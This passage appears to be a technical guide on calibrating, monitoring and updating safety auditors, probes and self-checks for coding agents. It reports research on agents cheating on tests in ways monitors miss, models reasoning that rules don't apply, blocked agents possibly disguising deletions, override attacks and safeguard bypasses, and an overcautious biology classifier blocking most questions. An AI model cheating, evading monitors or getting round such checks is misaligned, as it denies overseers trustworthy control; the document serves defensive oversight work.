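A small false positive rate per action can still produce a false alarm in most sessions. Gao calculates that if each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of causing an alarm, ten steps have a 40% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.95^10). By the same formula, auto mode's 0.4% rate would give a harmless session with 200 judged actions a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. The real figure is probably lower, because false alarms tend to cluster on the same kinds of command.

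To calibrate on whole sessions, a developer can take the highest score in each harmless session and set the threshold using those maxima. Each session then counts as one example, so the minimum of 59 examples means 59 sessions, however many actions they contain.

Gao tested monitors this way on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads tool outputs with planted instructions. The monitors predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction, using its activations alone or together with the text. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of harmful and harmless examples, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest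 scores. If those score above nearly all the harmful cases, the monitor will miss nearly all the harmful cases at that threshold, however well it ranks the rest.

Two other monitors had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but their false alarm rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20%. Gao had calibrated them on 100 cases, which was enough, and calculated that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher less than 0.2% of the time. The harmless test cases must therefore have differed from those used for calibration. A second benchmark had only 23 harmless calibration cases, so the method set no threshold, which is more useful than setting an unsupported one.

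*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports a similar failure for agents' tool calls. When researchers set a threshold under one test condition and kept it for another, the violations it was meant to limit rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating under the new condition cut the average to 0.04%. But where the score carried almost no information, the system could stay within the limit only by intervening needlessly 84% of the time.

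### Why a self-check needs on-policy examples

All these methods assume that the calibration examples resemble the actions the judge will rate in use. For a separate auditor, the developer can record the agent's actions and run the auditor on the recordings. A self-checking agent has to rate actions it has just taken instead, because of self-attribution bias.

If a developer calibrates a self-check on another model's patches, the scores will be more lenient in deployment, where the model checks its own patches. The self-check will then raise fewer false alarms but also let more harmful patches through. The developer sees only that users complain less about false alarms, which looks like an improvement.

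Setting the false positive rate on-policy is fairly easy. The developer runs the agent on ordinary tasks, collects a self-rating after each action, has people check that the actions were harmless, and uses those ratings to set the threshold. If the model is equally lenient toward everything it does, this lowers the threshold by the right amount. But if it is more lenient toward its harmful actions, as GPT-5 was with its broken patches, its ratings separate harmful from harmless actions less well, and no threshold can fully fix that.

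The miss rate is much harder to measure on-policy, because the agent must first do something harmful on its own, and even Anthropic had only 52 such actions for testing auto mode. The developer of a self-check could therefore know its false positive rate quite precisely but have only a vague idea of how often it misses harmful actions. Planted examples would provide the missing test cases for a separate auditor, but for a self-check they bring back the off-policy problem, because the agent didn't produce those actions itself.

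### Noticing when the threshold is out of date

Once a judge is in use, nobody tells it which verdicts were wrong, so its accuracy can fall without any visible sign. One thing a developer can watch without labels is the distribution of scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, keeps a window of the most recent scores and compares it with a fixed set from the start of monitoring, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

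D = the largest gap, at any score, between the share of recent scores below it and the share of original scores below it

For example, if 90% of the original scores were below 3 and only 65% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit, which Leong sets by running the monitor on streams in which nothing has changed.

In 800 test runs with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor correctly detected the change 86.8% of the time. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 further inputs on average to do so. The changes were easy to spot, though, because the stream usually switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. On mixed production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong first recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. A coding agent's traffic is also mixed, since the agent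 may edit text in the morning and manage servers in the afternoon, and the server work would naturally get higher risk scores.

An alarm of this kind shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the judge has become less accurate. Scores may rise because the agent has new tasks, and accuracy can also fall while the distribution stays the same. To measure accuracy, someone has to check at least some of the verdicts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

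error rate = machine-measured error on unchecked cases + (human-measured error − machine-measured error) on checked cases

Suppose a stronger model disagrees with 3% of an auditor's verdicts on 10,000 actions that people haven't checked. On 200 actions that people have checked, they judge 5% of the verdicts wrong, and the stronger model disagrees with 4%. The stronger model's figure is one percentage point too low on the checked actions, so adding one point to the 3% gives an estimated auditor error rate of 4%. This estimate is correct on average even if the stronger model is inaccurate, but it will be noisier.

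The method raises an alarm when the average error since monitoring began is clearly above the original error plus a tolerance. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the developer checks the results every day. Because it averages over the whole period, it is slow to detect a sudden rise in error after a long stable period.

When an alarm turns out to be justified, the developer can recalibrate on recent traffic. A fairly small number of human judgements can correct a judge that is uniformly too strict or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this on exam essays with a pass mark of 600 points. The harshest of the cheaper judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting its scores by the average difference from human scores on 100 essays cut this to 10%. But the judge now wrongly passed 16% of all essays, so it still got about a quarter wrong, because the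 correction fixed its overall severity without improving its judgement of individual essays.

A judge that gives only verdicts, without probabilities, can also be recalibrated. Plaud and colleagues query the judge once per labelled example, using logit bias to set a randomly chosen threshold, and fit a correction from the verdicts. Each verdict gives little information, so the method needs more labelled examples than it would if the probabilities were visible.

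It's safer to recalibrate the threshold on recent actions that someone has checked and found harmless than to keep resetting it so that the judge always flags the same share of live traffic, say 0.1%. Flagging a fixed share keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but if the agent starts to do more harm, the threshold rises with the scores and the number of alarms stays the same. When the threshold is set on harmless actions, an increase in harmful ones produces more alarms.

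Sometimes the fault is in the software around the judge. A reasoning model may reach its output token limit before it gives a verdict, and a program that reads the empty reply as a default score will hide the failure. With a limit of 16 tokens, Leong got no valid scores in 100 attempts from any of three reasoning models: o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On harmless prompts, o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time. Moving the threshold can't fix this, so the developer should count missing verdicts separately and treat each one as a failed check.

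## Changing or replacing the auditor

Moving the threshold changes how many actions an auditor blocks, but not how it scores them. If an auditor keeps treating "clean up old branches" as permission to delete branches on a shared server, the developer can edit its written policy, retrain it or replace it with another model.

| Change | Time | Data | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the written policy | Minutes to write, plus the tests | A few cases on each side of the new rule | Harmful cases after loosening a rule, harmless ones after tightening it |
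| Retrain the weights | Weeks, in two updates at Anthropic | New rules, many generated examples and a pool of ordinary traffic | The threshold, old attacks, and harmless cases that resemble harmful ones |
| Replace the model | Mostly the time spent on trial runs | Logged actions and a fixed test set | Everything, including the policy's wording |

### Editing the written policy

People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and a traditional safety classifier learns to reproduce those labels without being given the policy itself. When the policy changes, people have to update the examples and retrain the classifier.

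OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that judge content against a policy the developer supplies in each call. Each model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict. An edited policy takes effect with the next call, without retraining.

The two models are public versions of an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. This taught it to apply a policy it was given, which should help it apply rules written later.

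When OpenAI launches a product, it often starts with strict policies and uses a lot of computation to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. Starting strict is also useful for an agent's auditor, because users soon complain to the developer about rules that are too tight, whereas a rule that is too loose may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

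OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results from a test in which each model applied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy:

| Model | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
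| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no policy training) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (no policy training) | 32.1% |

The models could get most of their individual verdicts right and still have these scores. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were six, and a model was right about each one 88% of the time independently of the others, it would get all six right 46% of the time. Training made much more difference than size. It added 14 points to the larger open model's score, which was less than 3 points above the smaller model's.

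OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. An auditor that reads a policy is therefore most useful when the rules change often or when examples are scarce, as examples of agents overstepping are. A trained classifier may be worth the effort once the rules are stable. OpenAI uses both for topics such as biology, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner assesses it.

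A policy-reading model also writes out its reasoning, so a developer may be able to see which sentence of the policy it misread. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy, so the developer should test a correction rather than assume it addresses the real cause.

The policy training may have made the models easier to manipulate. In a chat test where a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b passed 73% of cases and the original gpt-oss-120b passed 78%. The smaller safeguard model passed 51%, compared with 64% for its original. OpenAI doesn't intend the safeguard models for chat, but tool outputs can contain similar attacks, so the developer of an auditor that reads them should test for this.

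### Rule slots in Claude Code and Codex

Customers can edit part of the policy in both auto mode and Auto-review. In auto mode, Anthropic supplies a fixed template that explains how to work out what a command really does and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic lets customers add to or replace four lists of rules within it:

| List | Effect |
|---|---|
| Environment | Describes the organisation and names the servers, storage and services it trusts |
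| Hard denies | Block an action whatever the user has asked for |
| Soft denies | Block an action unless an exception or an explicit request covers it |
| Allow | Makes exceptions to the soft denies |

The rules are ordinary sentences. One default exception, which the software developer Willison printed from the program, lets the agent delete local files within the project but doesn't cover irreversibly destroying files that already existed. A team worried about losing branches could add a soft deny against deleting any server branch the user hasn't named. If this blocked too much routine work, the team could add an exception for branches that its automated tests create.

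A customer can easily delete rules by accident, because a customer's list replaces the built-in one unless it contains the marker "$defaults". If the team adds its rule about branches without the marker, it loses every built-in soft deny, including those against force-pushing and deploying to production. With the marker, the list also includes Anthropic's changes in later releases. Customers usually want this, but it means the auditor's policy can change without the customer editing anything. Anthropic provides commands that print the rules in force, have a model look for ambiguous or redundant custom rules, and restore the defaults.

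Customers can also put rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, but both the agent and the classifier read it. If a new line there leads to fewer blocks, the agent may be behaving better or the classifier may have become more lenient. The four lists avoid this ambiguity because they are written for the classifier. The classifier ignores lists stored in the project's own settings files, since a downloaded project could otherwise add its own exceptions.

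One developer's exception can override a soft deny set by the organisation. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a permission rule, which ordinary code enforces before the action reaches the classifier.

In Codex, an organisation can replace the organisation-specific part of Auto-review's policy, and individual users can write their own policy if their organisation hasn't set one. OpenAI advises them to copy the whole default and then edit it. Codex also saves transcripts of past reviews, so they can study earlier decisions before changing the rules. If the reviewer keeps seeing harmless routine actions, OpenAI recommends slightly extending what the sandbox permits instead of changing the policy so that the reviewer approves them.

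Some mistakes are hard to fix by editing the auditor's prompt. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the auditor treated a user's words as permitting more than they did. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

### When a looser rule lets too much through

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, studied a system that repeatedly edits its own safety instructions. A chat model worked under a set of instructions and filters, and a second model read its failures and proposed one change at a time. The researchers kept a change only if harmful behaviour didn't rise on a separate set of cases, needless refusals didn't rise noticeably, and at least one of the two fell. Only two of the first eleven distinct proposals passed. Automatic checks had already rejected five of the eleven, four because their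 wording weakened safety.

Both successful edits told Claude Haiku 4.5 to refuse less. One told it not to refuse on general legal grounds when a request fell outside a list of serious harms. When the researchers gave the same edited instructions to GPT-5.3-Codex, 10.7% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 5.3% under the original instructions and 1.3% with none. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't been refusing harmless requests, so the edits couldn't improve its results there. It did worse with the edited instructions than with none on ten cases and better on four, but the test was small and this difference could be chance.

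A later version told the model that the filters had found no sign of harm and that it should complete the task. The filters searched for keywords, so attackers could avoid them by replacing letters with digits. On requests disguised this way, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of the harmful tasks, compared with none when it had no safety instructions. Each model faced only about 25 such tasks, so 16% is about four. Rewording that message so that it no longer implied the request was safe brought the figure back to zero.

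These were instructions to the model doing the work, so the numbers don't apply to an auditor. But an exception in an auditor's policy can likewise cover harmful actions that its author didn't foresee. So after loosening a rule, the developer should rerun the harmful cases as well as the harmless ones that prompted the change.

### Retraining the weights

Retraining used to depend on people labelling new examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a method in which language models produce most of them. The paper introduced the type of filter that Cunningham and colleagues later made cheaper to run. The method has six steps:

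1. People write a constitution, a list of harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful side includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless side includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.
2. A model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes requests in each category, along with answers to them.
3. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in, because a refusal under a "harmful" label would teach the classifier the wrong lesson.
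4. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, using known tricks for getting past safeguards.
5. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifier on the whole collection.
6. They choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks without exceeding set limits on false alarms.

The first prototype was very hard to get past, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat website. An improved version that kept the original rules refused about 1.7%. A third system, with narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked more than 95% of a new set of attacks.

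Including training examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution improved the classifiers' resistance to attacks by more than 40%, even though every version also trained on ordinary harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the examples helped the classifiers recognise the harmless requests used to set the thresholds. With fewer false alarms on those requests, a developer can set a stricter threshold. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding topics that a classifier wrongly refused, adding them to the harmless half and retraining the classifier.

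The results support OpenAI's finding about trained classifiers. Classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more attacks than a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, even when the prompt included 32 examples. The best starting point was a Haiku model that hadn't yet been trained as a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suspect that chatbot training teaches a model a notion of harm that conflicts with the constitution.

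A developer could use the same method for an agent's auditor. The harmful side might include deleting shared branches after a vague request, and the harmless side might include deleting a branch that the user named. The generated examples would have to be whole sessions in which the users' messages and tool calls fit together, and these are probably harder to write convincingly than a single question and answer.

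### Two updates to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a biology classifier that blocked almost all questions on the subject. When the classifier flags a question, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an update that August. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

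That figure measures how often the classifier fires, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally fire on harmful requests and on professional research with possible harmful uses, but it didn't publish a miss rate or the amount of training data. The update probably removed mostly false alarms, since the original classifier was broad, but a higher threshold would also have reduced fallbacks. Only a comparison of misses can show how much better the new classifier is at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

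Anthropic retrained another classifier in at most 18 days. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic announced a new classifier on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, a problem Anthropic left for later updates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards.

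Retraining changes the auditor's scores, so the developer has to set the threshold again and check more than average performance. Sharma and colleagues recommend separate tests for old weaknesses, because a classifier that is better overall may have become much worse against one kind of attack. False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of request. Their chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of a set of expert-level ones. Similarly, an auditor of coding agents might have a low overall false-alarm rate but constantly interrupt the few people who manage servers.

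### Swapping one auditor for another

A developer may replace the auditor because a better or cheaper model has come out, or because the old one is being withdrawn. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and what the user wanted. But a larger model isn't always the better judge. On OpenAI's policy test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b slightly outscored GPT-5 Thinking.

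In their accounts of auto mode and Auto-review, Anthropic and OpenAI each describe parts of the process of replacing an auditor, but neither describes all of it. The procedure below combines those parts and fills the gaps with ordinary software practice.

1. Freeze a test set. Choose the cases and their correct verdicts before seeing any results from the new auditor, and keep some cases that nobody uses for tuning it. Anthropic's three sets for auto mode (ordinary tool calls, real overstepping and synthetic data leaks) are a good model.
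2. Replay logged actions through both auditors. Each should receive exactly what it would have received at the time, which means that the logs must contain the user's messages and any other inputs as well as the commands.
3. Match the old false positive rate. If the old auditor blocks 40 of 10,000 harmless actions, set the new one's threshold so that it also blocks 40. Otherwise it may catch more harmful actions only because it is stricter.
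4. Compare the misses case by case, and look for any pattern among the new ones.
5. Run the new auditor in shadow on live traffic, and record how often it disagrees with the old one, how long it takes and how often it fails to return a verdict.
6. Release it to a small share of sessions. Assign whole sessions to one auditor or the other, because the limits on repeated denials count across a session.
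7. Keep a way back. Store the old model's version, policy, threshold and input format together, since an old threshold is useless with a new model.

The second step needs reliable labels, and user approvals are poor labels. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on logged actions that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. But users may approve actions they shouldn't. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If a new auditor blocks an action that a user once approved, the block may be correct.

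To find out which of two auditors makes fewer mistakes, people only have to check the actions on which they disagree, perhaps 60 out of 10,000. When the auditors give the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so those actions don't affect the comparison. However, checking only the disagreements won't find harmful actions that both auditors let through.

Comparing only the total number of missed attacks before and after an update can hide new weaknesses. At the rates Apollo Research measured when it retested auto mode's classifier, an auditor that had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks would catch 60 of those after an update but miss about 18 that it had previously caught. Total misses would fall from 120 to about 78, but the developer would still want to know what the 18 new misses had in common.

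With few cases, even a large improvement may be luck. Suppose the old auditor misses 9 of 52 real cases, and the new one catches 6 of those but misses 2 that the old one caught. The miss rate falls from 17% to 10%. If the two auditors were equally good, each of the 8 changed verdicts would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur 29% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, the new auditor would need at least 6 gains with no losses, or at least 8 gains with one loss.

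Replay and shadow runs also can't show how the agent would react to the new auditor. If the new auditor blocks a deletion that the old one allowed, the log still continues as if the deletion had happened. An agent that was actually blocked might find a safer way, ask the user or try to disguise the deletion. Only the limited release tests these reactions. Trębacz and colleagues track escalation rates, approvals and rejections, delays, user overrides and commands that the reviewer often flags, and the same measures would suit a trial. The trial has to include enough actions, because an auditor that blocks 0.4% of them produces about 100 blocks in 25,000 actions.

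The developer shouldn't change how results are measured while replacing an auditor. Khan and colleagues used a language model to grade their results and later found that it had counted some harmless summaries of a planted instruction as obedience to it. After they corrected the grader, the new scores were no longer comparable with the old ones. In another case, their system rejected an edit because one result was missing, which made 1 failure in 89 cases look worse than 1 in 90. They fixed this by comparing only cases with results from both versions.

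Finally, the developer may not always be able to return to the old auditor. If it runs on a rented model, the provider can withdraw that model. The developer then needs another tested auditor in reserve or has to go back to human approval, which Anthropic's experiment suggests is a weak substitute when people are clicking through many requests.

### Changes that nobody announces

A provider can also change a rented model without telling its customers. It may adjust the weights, compress them to save money or move the model to different hardware, all while keeping the same model name. An auditor's verdicts could then change even though the developer hasn't touched its policy or threshold.

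*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes to a model served through an API. The method sends the model the letter "x" and requests a one-token reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so a token with a 50% chance has a value of about −0.69. Almost any change to the model's weights slightly alters these values, even when the reply stays the same.

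The numbers also vary a little between identical requests, because the servers process requests in changing groups and on different machines. The researchers therefore collect several replies from before and after a possible change and average each token's log probability. They then calculate

S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean before − mean after|

Suppose one token's mean moves from −0.50 to −0.80 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00. The differences are 0.30 and 0.20, so S is 0.25. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate S. If random splits rarely produce a value as large as 0.25, the model has probably changed.

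Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It could detect changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although it did less well with LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less. They compared it with two other methods, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Method | AUROC for detecting a change | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
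|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the wording of replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is small enough to be uncertain, but the difference in cost is enormous. The researchers then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or less than one per service per year. Almost all involved open models hosted by other companies, and none involved the 19 OpenAI services in the study. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes. Two hosting companies said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

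This method detects a change but doesn't identify its cause or show whether the auditor has become worse. A developer who gets an alarm should rerun the frozen test set and reset the threshold if necessary. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace provided them. Without them, a developer can rerun part of the test set on a schedule, which costs more but measures the auditor's verdicts directly.

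Auditors built into products need similar care, because a new release can change the model or the default rules. Developers should record the program version, the auditor's model and the full policy in force.

### What a developer can change in a self-check

Developers can edit a self-check's question and test the new wording by asking it in a copy of the conversation that the agent never sees. This doesn't work when the agent rates itself in the same turn as it acts, because it reads the rating instruction before acting and the wording could affect what it does.

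Retraining a self-checking agent can also affect its other work. Anthropic could produce a new cybersecurity classifier in 18 days without retraining Fable 5. If Fable 5 had made the judgement itself, the same correction would have required retraining the model that customers use for coding and retesting its ordinary work. Claude learned its self-assessment rules in training, so changing a rule requires either more training or a longer instruction that may conflict with what Claude has already learned.

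A developer can't replace a self-check's judgement, or return to an earlier one, without doing the same to the whole agent. If the developer sends the question to another model, the check is no longer a self-check.

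## What happens to each check when the agent is retrained

Developers retrain agents to make them write better code, follow instructions more closely or stop doing things like deleting shared branches after a vague request. Each update affects the checks on the agent, even if the developer doesn't change them. How much work a check then needs depends mainly on what it shares with the agent.

| Check | What a new agent version does to it | Refit | Recalibrate | Retest |
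|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | Changes its judgement along with the agent's behaviour | Only by training the agent further | Yes, on the new agent's own actions | Yes |
| Observer role | Gives it new weights, while its training examples describe the old agent | Probably, with fresh samples from the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Activation probe | Shifts the activations it reads | Often after fine-tuning, rarely after compression | Yes, every time | Yes |
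| Different model | Leaves it unchanged, but gives it new behaviour to judge | Only if tests show new misses | If the false positive rate has moved | Yes, on the new agent's actions |

A developer who runs the self-check in a fresh context can also keep the old version of the model as the judge and update only the agent. The judge is then a separate model from the agent, and the developer can maintain it like any other auditor model.

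### Self-checks change with the agent

An update can improve a self-check. Larger versions of Claude, for example, assessed conversations more accurately. An update can also make the model worse at applying the rules it learned.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking those rules. In one experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120.

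The models' justifications for harmful answers matter most for a self-check. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same reinforcement learning, the original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues didn't ask the models to judge their own answers, but a model that has learned to reason that its rules don't apply might well do the same when asked whether it broke one.

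Some effects of the earlier training survived. After reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on text tasks unlike those in training. The experiments were deliberately hostile, so an ordinary update would probably do less damage. But reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks also made one of the constitution-trained models lie more on an honesty test. So a developer can't assume that an update meant only to improve coding will leave self-reports as honest as before.

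### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, but the training examples describe its behaviour when the developer collected them. The model could therefore end up giving explanations that are accurate only for its earlier behaviour.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to say how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers took the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and never updated them. During training they minimised

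error on the explanations + λ × change from the original behaviour

where λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. The behaviour still drifted somewhat. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The training example then says that removing the hint changes the answer, which is no longer true.

In cases like this, where the old and new behaviour needed different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figures were 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. When Guo and colleagues set λ to zero, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

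The model's explanations also changed when other training changed its behaviour. Guo and colleagues mixed in training data such as real user conversations, or empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic, without adding any explanations of the new behaviour. The resulting model explained its new behaviour better than a version given only the explanation training did.

In an experiment that varied the share of training examples matching the model's current behaviour, the model's explanations tracked that behaviour at 70% but collapsed at 60%. These thresholds come from one model and one task, and a test with different learning rates suggested that the share of matching examples isn't the only condition.

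Guo and colleagues always ran the explanation training alongside the other training. Their results therefore support including it in every update, but don't show that explanations would keep up if the developer trained the model once to explain itself and then retrained it for months on coding alone.

Another approach is to add self-reporting through a detachable set of weights. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small adapter that developers train once on a base model and then attach to fine-tuned versions of it. Developers can ask a fine-tuned version, "How did your behavior change after finetuning?" (an example from *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026). This suits updates well because the question is about the change. The adapter can also bring out behaviour that the base model already had, though less reliably.

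### The observer and the agent affect each other

An observer role's training examples can also become outdated. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained the observer on answers from the original assistant, but this also changed the assistant, because the two roles share weights. To limit the drift, the researchers alternated the observer's training with on-policy distillation, in which the assistant writes its own replies and is trained to match the original model's probabilities for each word more closely. This preserved the assistant's abilities and kept the observer's examples roughly accurate.

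The assistant still changed a little, and the observer's mean AUROC fell from 0.907 on the original assistant's replies to 0.899 on the altered one's. The researchers had tried to keep the two assistants alike, so this very small drop shows only that an observer can work almost as well after a slight change to the assistant. An agent version that works differently could cause a much larger drop.

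An average can also hide opposite changes. On the altered assistant, most of the study's oversight methods did better at detecting sycophancy but worse at detecting cheating on coding tasks. The coding result matters more to developers of coding agents, although that test had only 40 cases.

Training the observer changed the assistant, so training the assistant may also change the observer. If an update taught the assistant to hide its mistakes, the observer could pick up some of that habit through the shared weights. The researchers consider this plausible but didn't test it. They suggest training both roles together, using samples from the current assistant, which would at least keep the observer's examples up to date.

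### Why a frozen probe goes wrong

A frozen probe scores the agent's activations the same way after an update, so its scores can become inaccurate if the update changes how the agent represents a destructive command.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes again. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Across 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update, the results depended heavily on the kind of update:

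| Update | Share of probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Share that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes trained before a model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests performed worse afterwards, while quantisation alone didn't cause a comparable drop in performance.

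The information usually survived the update, since new probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. Another repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies it before the old probe. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 damaged cases in one set of tests. However, a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a safety check.

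After the agent is retrained, a probe can rank cases as well as before and still have the wrong threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then applied them to later public versions of the same models. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one, yet AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058.

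A developer who checks only AUROC would miss nearly all of this. In a larger set of comparisons, a rule based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim's alternative, which uses the average and spread of the new scores on stored harmless prompts, detected 91.8% of those cases and gave a false alarm in about 10% of the others.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first part of the study. The mapping repair alone didn't do this. The rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 tests with one type of mapping, and in 13 with another. This is consistent with Duan, who judged repairs by AUROC, but it means a developer who repairs a probe with a mapping also has to reset its threshold.

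A change in the agent's behaviour can also make a probe less accurate. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. If the new agent runs much longer sessions than the old one, its probe may need new training examples even when the activations still mean the same thing.

### A separate auditor meets new behaviour

Retraining the agent doesn't alter a separate auditor's weights, policy or threshold. The auditor's miss rate can still change, because the agent may start making mistakes that are harder to spot.

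Khursheed and colleagues rewarded agents for cheating, then had three Claude models monitor them, each set to a 2% false positive rate. On software tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the constitution-trained agents than by the original agent. The constitution-trained agents seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to detect. An auditor can therefore miss more of the cheating in use after the agent changes, even if its score on a fixed test set stays the same.

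The source of the test cases also matters. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2026) as showing that monitors trained on cheating that researchers prompted may miss cheating learned through reinforcement learning. A developer who replaces an auditor can replay old logs through the new one, but those logs are weak evidence about a new agent. The developer also needs recordings of the new agent at work, and people to check a sample of the actions the auditor allowed.

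### When verdicts become rewards

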